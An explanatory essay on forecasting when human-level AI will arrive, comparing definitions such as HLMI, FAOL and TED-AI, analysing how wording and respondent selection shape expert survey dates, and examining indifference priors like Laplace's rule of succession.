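# Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, and using vague priors when experts disagree

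## What a forecast of human-level AI states

Human-level AI broadly means artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. An AI timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some calculate how much computing power such a system would need, and others extend recent trends in what AI can do. Their dates range from next year to the next century. In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for early dates, and Ege Erdil, a researcher known for later ones. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that one would produce AIs more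 competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it around a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Someone who cannot settle such a dispute still has to believe something about the date. One option is a vague prior, where the forecaster spreads probability widely and tries to assume as little as possible. Whether this is a sensible fallback depends partly on what a forecast contains: an event, probabilities over dates, and some conditions that forecasters often leave unstated.

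### Which event

People who seem to disagree about a date are sometimes forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines. They include the first system with some particular capability, the first impact in the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

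Two of the most cited definitions come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can outperform people at every task and do it for less money. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once people could build machines that outperform human workers in every occupation, also for less money. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The dates by which respondents gave each event a 50% chance were about 70 years apart, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, which suggests the two events should fall close together.

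A third definition is narrower. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This definition excludes all physical work and any jobs that people invent later.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gives three examples of the threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses the term top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for AI that equals or surpasses the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

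A hard case shows how far these come apart. Imagine an AI that outdoes every expert at mathematics but cannot run a restaurant kitchen.

| Definition | What has to be true | Does the mathematician without a kitchen count? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No. Boning a fish is a task |
| FAOL | People could build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply | No, as long as nobody could build a machine that does a chef's job |
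| 99% of remote jobs | AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs people now do fully remotely | The kitchen is irrelevant. It counts only if it can also do the bookkeeping, the customer support and the rest |
| TED-AI | An AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Mathematics alone is too little, but a clumsy hand with a knife is no obstacle |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world on a large scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress | Yes, if its mathematics speeds up technology that much; otherwise no |

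AI at the end of 2026 is close to this case. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed were still only a prediction, which Erdil made for 2027. Strength in mathematics also doesn't automatically carry over to office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If he is right, today's systems also fail the remote-work definition, even though it requires no physical skill.

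### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible arrival date and to the possibility that human-level AI never arrives. F(t) is the probability that it has arrived by the end of year t. F never decreases, and it levels off at one minus the probability that human-level AI never arrives.

Three numbers summarize this curve. The mode is the most likely year, the one in which F rises most steeply. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date F reaches 10% to the date it reaches 90%, which leaves a 20% chance that the event falls outside it. If a forecaster gives more than 10% to "never", the interval has no upper end because F does not reach 90%. Timeline distributions nearly always have a long right tail, with probability concentrated in the earlier years and declining slowly after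 that, because the event cannot arrive before today but there is no limit to how late it can come. The tail makes the median later than the mode, sometimes much later.

For example, Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, which Ord reproduced in his Forethought essay, has 2028 as its mode, or single most likely year, but gives only a 27% probability to arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Within that interval, the 40% of probability before the median spans about three years, and the 40% after it spans more than twenty.

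Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term. This gives a 28% chance that human-level AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Although the next term is the most likely, a government that planned only for that term would be ignoring a 28% chance that human-level AI arrives sooner and a 37% chance that it arrives later.

Any single year leaves out most of this information. Kokotajlo's curve peaks at 2028, but he thought arrival by then was unlikely. "2030", or "four years from now", is better, but Ord expects almost everyone to take it to mean about three to five years, when Kokotajlo had put 10% on arrival within about a year and another 10% on a wait of more than 25. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the whole curve would paraphrase it as having no idea, since arrival could be next year or six presidential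 terms away. That paraphrase does undersell the information in the distribution, as Ord admits, because a 63% chance of arrival within two presidential terms is a strong claim, but it is still less misleading than "four years".

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers then reported the group's newer forecasts as a postponement. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), some of these reports implied that the group had been confident of 2027, and some compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, which is about two and a half years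 later if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measured from the 2027 mode, the change appears to be about three and a half years. The delay was real, but comparing the old mode with the new median, a mistake the scenario's title invited, inflated it by about a year.

### Priors and updating

A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before considering some evidence, and updating is revising those probabilities as the evidence warrants. Under Bayes's theorem, the updated odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to human-level AI arriving before 2029. Seeing a result that is three times as likely if AI arrives before then as if it doesn't would change the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A result that is equally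 likely either way should not change the forecast, however striking it is.

A large update of this kind came in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect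 it in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The distribution that Ord reproduced therefore no longer represents Kokotajlo's views.

How much a forecast should change in light of new evidence depends on which event it predicts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and have no bearing on whether an AI that excels at AI research can go on to match experts in all other fields, where data may be much harder to collect. By this argument, METR's findings give someone who doubted that second step in October no reason to doubt it less in December.

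### Feasible, adopted, undisturbed

Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." By that standard, full automation of labor could arrive while every restaurant in the world still employs human cooks, because owners have not bought the machines, the law forbids them, or replacing a kitchen takes years. Grace and colleagues defined feasibility more exactly for individual tasks, counting a task as feasible if a lab with top resources could get an AI to do it in under a year, even if no lab chose to.

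The remote-jobs question also concerns what AI systems would be able to do. Ord's definition of transformative AI involves both capability and adoption. An AI could be capable of taking over the world without ever doing so, but half of humanity becomes unemployable only after employers have adopted AI. A forecaster who expects slow adoption can consistently give an early date for AI that could take over the world and a late one for AI that makes half of humanity unemployable. It is hard to tell from outside whether capability or adoption is holding AI back, since an office that makes little use of it may be slow to change or may have found that the AI cannot do the job. Patel, who points to missing learning abilities, claims that AI's inability to do the job is an important part of the explanation.

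Forecasts also differ in what they assume about disruptions and delays. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but attached no such assumption to the FAOL question. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that it had been unclear on this point. Its supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, set a similar condition in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If there is no slowdown, he sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

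To get an overall prediction from a forecast that assumes no interference, a reader has to include the chance of interference. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if governments or companies do, and thinks such a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Quoting the 50% without its condition overstates the forecaster's view. A pause that delayed AI past 2030 would not show that the 50% forecast was wrong, because that forecast assumed no slowdown.

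### Whether vague milestones are any use

Ord argues that terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common synonym for human-level AI, are useful for planning, although some commentators conclude from the muddle of definitions that they are useless. He compares human-level AI to a cloud partway up a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers who see the cloud from the ground can pack ropes for the stretch with poor visibility and cameras for the view from above. The haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered the cloud, but they are eventually plainly inside it and later plainly above it, and their plans prove to be good ones. Ord grants that the concepts lose much of their use near the cloud's boundary, and that we are already entering the haze. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026, for example, argued that existing frontier systems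 should count as AGI.

That concession invites the objection that Ord's own milestones will also blur as they come near, which is a problem if the aim is something measurable. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over from humanity", as they have over AGI, and it is unclear how to tell people who are permanently unemployable from those who are just unemployed.

Ord accepts that his milestones are vague and might be reached at different times, but he defends them as suited to his purpose, which is to know by when work on the dangers of AI has to be finished. With a precise definition, such as AI doing 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline he cares about. It would also draw attention to the last few jobs, which might stay with humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships and have little to do with how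 powerful AI has become. Mowshowitz similarly writes that it is highly useful to speak of a point at which recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI, has clearly begun, even though it will not begin at an exact moment.

Both sides have a case, and which is stronger depends on how far away the forecast date is. A three-year disagreement about exactly when human-level AI arrived would matter little for a forecast with a median of 2040, such as Erdil's. But Kokotajlo now places more than half of his probability before 2029, and a three-year disagreement would cover that whole period. For dates so close, a narrower milestone like the superhuman AI researcher is easier to check, though, as Tadepalli pointed out, it may reveal little about when AI will match people at everything else.

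## What surveyed experts predict, and how the wording changes it

In a survey, researchers describe a milestone in a sentence or two and ask hundreds of people when they expect it to happen. Respondents can't ask what the wording means, so any vagueness in it affects their forecasts. Researchers have surveyed AI experts this way since at least 2009. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a short questionnaire they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their respondents expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years. The largest and longest-running series of surveys began in 2016 under Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

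### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2022, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in the previous year at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 they expanded the survey to six publication venues and invited about 20,000 people. Each respondent who forecast HLMI or FAOL gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, which is one of several ways to combine forecasts. The group's "50% date" is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

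| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT launched. Over the same two periods, the FAOL date moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

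Dates for narrower milestones changed much less. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 estimated when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment-processing website. These dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within a decade, so the dates had less room to change. Even so, a 13-year change in the date when AI could do *every* task is hard to reconcile with a one-year change in the dates for particular tasks. Researchers may have revised their general impression of AI more than their estimates of what it would be able to do and when.

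As of December 2026, the 2023 survey responses are more than three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations moved earlier again. A newer survey of AI researchers, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. This policy preference affects how to read the HLMI dates, which assume undisrupted science. A deliberate slowdown would arguably break that assumption.

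### Tasks and occupations

The largest wording effect is the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for FAOL. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average, and the gap has to come from the questions. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

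Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has read only the phrase "every task". Second, only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption.

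A rough calculation shows that the missing assumption cannot explain much of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworks the 2023 data and gives more points on each curve. The HLMI curve passes 50% in 2047, while the FAOL curve does not reach 20% until 2051. If both questions describe the same event and respondents to the FAOL question simply allowed for disruption, they would have to give at least a 60% chance to a disruption severe enough to delay automation past the middle of the century to bring a figure of just over 50% down to 20%. It seems unlikely that AI researchers were that pessimistic, so most of the gap probably comes from the lead-in questions or from some difference in how people think about jobs and tasks.

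Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL, which seems to support the earlier date, although each projection covers only one area and HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

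If a list of four occupations can move a date by decades, respondents probably had no settled date for full automation and seem to have worked one out from whatever examples came to mind. Adamczewski found that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one of people who give almost no chance of full automation by then and another of people who are almost certain of it. Few respondents therefore hold a view close to the average, which does not reach 80% until 2843. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they do not split into two clusters.

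Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, partly because he found that writers report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL one. Readers who see only the HLMI date, 2047, are getting the earlier of two answers to what may be the same question. His combined estimate, which also uses a different averaging rule, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement. The 2073 date is a compromise between answers that differ by decades, and it doesn't show that respondents would choose that date if they thought longer. But combining the answers does make it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument.

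### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The form of the answer also affects the predictions. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each period. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so a respondent with a definite timeline distribution would give matching answers in either format.

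In 2023 they did not match. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among people who received fixed probabilities and 34 years away among people who received fixed years, or roughly 2040 against 2057. Grace and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show where the two formats part company. These are the median answers:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
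|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Years until the chance is 90% | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) typically answered 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically answered 30%, and they gave 50% only for a period of 40 years. The two wordings produced closer answers about a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents asked for a date said 40 years, and those asked for a probability gave 10% to arrival within 50 years.

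The wording also affects forecasts for nearer, more concrete milestones, such as the automation of retail sales work. Among respondents asked for the probability by fixed years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked for the year at fixed probabilities, about 85% gave a 50% date of 2043 or earlier, and most expected it considerably sooner.

Neither format is clearly better. A list of periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest to respondents that sensible answers are spread across that range. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% prompts people to name a date for something they may doubt will ever happen, and some gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the 50% date of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

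The question format alone can double the expected wait for HLMI, which suggests that respondents hold their dates loosely. Someone who says "twenty years" might have given probabilities that imply forty if asked in the other format. Respondents differ from each other even more. When they were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates, the 15th percentile of their answers for a 50% chance of HLMI was seven years away and the 85th percentile was fifty.

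Changes between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves. Grace and colleagues used almost the same questions in each round, so any bias from the question format should affect every round similarly and mostly cancel when rounds are compared. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, the move towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant for both HLMI and FAOL. Even the later of the two 2023 figures for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 figure for both formats combined, 37 years. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but much weaker evidence that they expected it in 2047.

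Some of the answers about what happens after HLMI raise a different doubt, about whether respondents had thought through how their answers fit together. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this figure senseless, because HLMI by definition already does every task better than people do, and a machine built so differently from a brain would not be only a little better. The answer is consistent, since "better" does not entail "vastly better". But the same respondents gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and just 20% to a dramatic speed-up in global technology within two years of HLMI. These figures are also compatible if the speed-up takes three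 or four years to arrive, but probably few people filling in a fifteen-minute survey had worked that out.

### Who answers

Only 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the results, and a reader named lilly later objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may have ignored the invitation and would probably have answered differently. A low response rate biases the results only if people's decision to answer is related to the views being measured.

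In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, Grace argues that the connection is weak. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, in many cases $50, to give people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace also considers a 15% response rate normal or high for this kind of survey. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%, and an analysis of 199 surveys found that those with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%.

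Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but she thinks there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them from the sample would lower the average probability for 2047 only from 50% to about 44%, a smaller change than switching between fixed years and fixed probabilities makes.

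This does not settle what the 85% who did not respond think. Some researchers may decline because they find the exercise silly, and Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents declined for reasons related to their opinions. Her strongest check compares respondents who had hardly thought about the subject with the other respondents. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. This is good evidence about the risk estimates but only indirect evidence about the predicted dates.

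AI Impacts measured one response bias that affects the predicted date. People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI sooner, but were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. If they had responded at the average rate, the survey's date would have been slightly earlier. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of invitees.

Publishing AI research may not make someone good at predicting when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but may lack general forecasting skill. Careful sampling of earlier groups also doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate.

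### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts new questions to the same group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), at regular intervals. According to its *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and members of the public. Its experts therefore know more about economics and policy than the AI Impacts respondents, and fewer of them do technical research.

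The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers on AGI from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The definition requires a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as measured by 2025 human performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is easier to meet than the one for HLMI, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

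The institute asked for the probability of AGI before 2100, and for its arrival date if it does arrive by then. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

The institute's heading for these results has experts expecting AGI "before 2100, with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. The year 2050 is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get an overall probability, the conditional one has to be multiplied by 0.8:

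| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so if probability accumulates evenly between those years, the overall median is 2057 or 2058. Leaving out the condition makes the experts' median look seven or eight years earlier than it is. It also hides the fact that their overall probability does not reach 90% this century.

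This result is approximate because it multiplies group medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, one panelist might be certain that AGI will arrive before 2100 but give only a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2050. A second might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. A third might answer 60% and 50% to the same questions. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' own overall probabilities for 2050 are 20%, 72% and 30%, with a median of 30%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those most confident of AGI also expect it soonest. The real answers probably come close to this pattern, but confirming it would require each expert's individual answers.

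In the same wave, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The total of 35% is higher than the chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their other answers, which is about 20%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a mean and the second comes from medians. An expert could also expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without expecting it to outperform professionals in every desk job. Still, someone who used the AGI date to estimate when AI will transform society would probably think the panel more cautious than it is.

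### Forecasting what a panel will say

The LEAP question is whether, and when, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. This gives the institute a way to decide who was right about an event with no sharp boundary, but it makes the forecast partly about the panel's opinion. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the panelists argue about it until 2050, the correct answer is 2050. The 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 should include any futures in which the technology exists but the panel never reaches a majority.

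A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI differently, as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person at a task is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a panelist who had the stricter standard in mind would give a later date.

Similar wording had already caused confusion in LEAP's first wave. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality. The report then presented the average answers as probabilities, so experts appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

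Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that the survey's scenarios left out a future in which progress more or less stopped. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that make coffee. Bouchard worried that this would anchor respondents to fast progress. Connacher Murphy, an author of the report, replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that a few of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

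Bouchard's later objection, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, was more damaging. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard's clearest example was a question about what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

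The two numbers would agree if panelists expected a unanimous vote and each reported the average share over all the ways things might go. A 23% chance of rapid progress would then give an expected share of 23%. But a unanimous vote is unlikely, given Murphy's example. If some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while others found it extremely ambitious, they would probably still disagree in 2030, when they could all see what had happened. A panelist who is certain of moderate progress might therefore predict that 20% of the panel will vote for "rapid", because people interpret the descriptions differently.

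Murphy defended the question because asking about other panelists' judgments lets the institute reward accurate answers, and he said the results could be read as probabilities if suitably qualified. The institute still changed its wording, and by December 2, 2025, both the report and the announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*, stated that the average expert expected 23% *of panelists* to say that reality was closest to the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits a blogger called titotal with persuading the institute.

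The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake. Panelists give the probability that a majority will agree, which is a yes-or-no event, so 80% really is a probability. As with the earlier question, they have to predict one another's views.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

A smaller group gave a much earlier date. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed their attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and none was later than 2045.

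The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Apart from the 90%, their wording is almost the same as that of FAOL, to which AI researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance by 2116, 83 years later than the attendees' date. Several things contribute to this gap. The 90% threshold excludes the jobs that are hardest to automate, which the FAOL question specifically prompted respondents to consider. The attendees had also seen over two more years of progress. And they were all asked to name a year for a given probability, the format that produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys. Among FAOL respondents who were asked in that format, the median was 70 years, or about 2093, which reduces the gap to 60 years.

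Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who attended the summit. People who think human-level AI is a century away have little reason to devote their careers to its dangers, and are unlikely to be invited to such a summit. Attendees were therefore there partly because they expected human-level AI early. One attendee complained that the organisers had also favoured people with a particular set of views, and that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about these risks.

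The 2033 estimate could still be right. People who have spent years on a question may know more about it than those who first consider it on a survey form, and most of the AI Impacts respondents had not made it a particular interest. But selection weakens the evidence from the attendees' agreement. The middle half of their estimates fell within a five-year range, which would be strong evidence if they had formed their views independently and if people who expected later dates had been equally likely to attend.

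The other surveys also select people, in less obvious ways. People may go into AI research because they expect a lot from it, while a panel with many economists and policy researchers may give more weight to how slowly institutions move. A larger sample does not remove these differences. A survey with 2,778 respondents can show quite precisely how published AI researchers would answer a given question, but the margin of error does not measure whether they are the right people to ask.

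All of these groups also answered before METR's findings on the acceleration of AI research in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that many people revised their timelines in response, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remained sceptical. The LEAP experts might also revise their late-2050s median, which dates from the spring.

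## Priors meant to express ignorance

Surveyed researchers gave dates for HLMI that differed by 17 years depending on the format of the question, so a reader might set expert opinion aside and start from no opinion. The principle of indifference looks like a way to do that. Gilboa (2013), in *The Principle of Indifference*, gives a simple version, in which each of n possible outcomes gets a probability of 1/n if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. For example, the faces of a die differ only in their markings, so each gets 1/6.

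A forecaster who wants to express ignorance about when human-level AI will arrive has to choose which possibilities to treat as equally likely, because arrival dates don't divide naturally into equal cases. Different choices can move the probability of arrival within ten years from 10% to 90%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied indifference to events that may or may not happen at each opportunity. In his example, someone knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants to estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that this chance is unknown but the same every day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

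Each year of AI research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed to produce human-level AI. Let p be the unknown chance that a given year succeeds.

1. For any particular p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N.
2. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the forecaster averages over all its values. The average is the integral of (1 − p)^N from 0 to 1, which is 1/(N + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of N + m failures in a row is 1/(N + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(N + 1) gives the chance of m more failures after N have already happened: (N + 1)/(N + m + 1).

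The chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + m + 1). For a single year it is 1/(N + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the trials began.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that matches any human at practically every cognitive task and costs no more than paying a person to do it. He counted 64 failed years from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, to 2020. The chance of 16 more failed years is 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson used this only as a starting point, then replaced the rule's assumptions with ones based on past technologies.

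Laplace believed that the Earth was about 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 sunrises, so his rule gave a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun would fail to rise the next day. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, he immediately added that the calculation applies only to someone who knows nothing else about why the sun rises. Many readers nevertheless found the result absurd and blamed the rule.

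His warning matters for AI too, because the only fact about AI that enters the calculation is that it has not yet reached human level. The forecast would be the same if research had made no progress since 1956. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI, but in 2026 it could just as easily make them too low.

### The assumptions inside the rule

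Before any trials, the rule gives the first one a 50% chance of success. Someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Seventy years of failure have since lowered the forecast, but Davidson argues that it is still too high because the initial estimate was so optimistic.

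According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, the economist John Maynard Keynes thought the derivation of the 50% contradicted itself, because it starts with a chance that could equally well be anything between 0 and 1 and concludes that the chance is 1/2. This isn't quite fair to Laplace. A person can be unsure of a coin's bias and still give heads a probability of 1/2, because 1/2 is the average of all the biases the coin might have. But the 50% is still a bad estimate for a research project, and nobody asked directly about the first year of AI research would have had to choose it.

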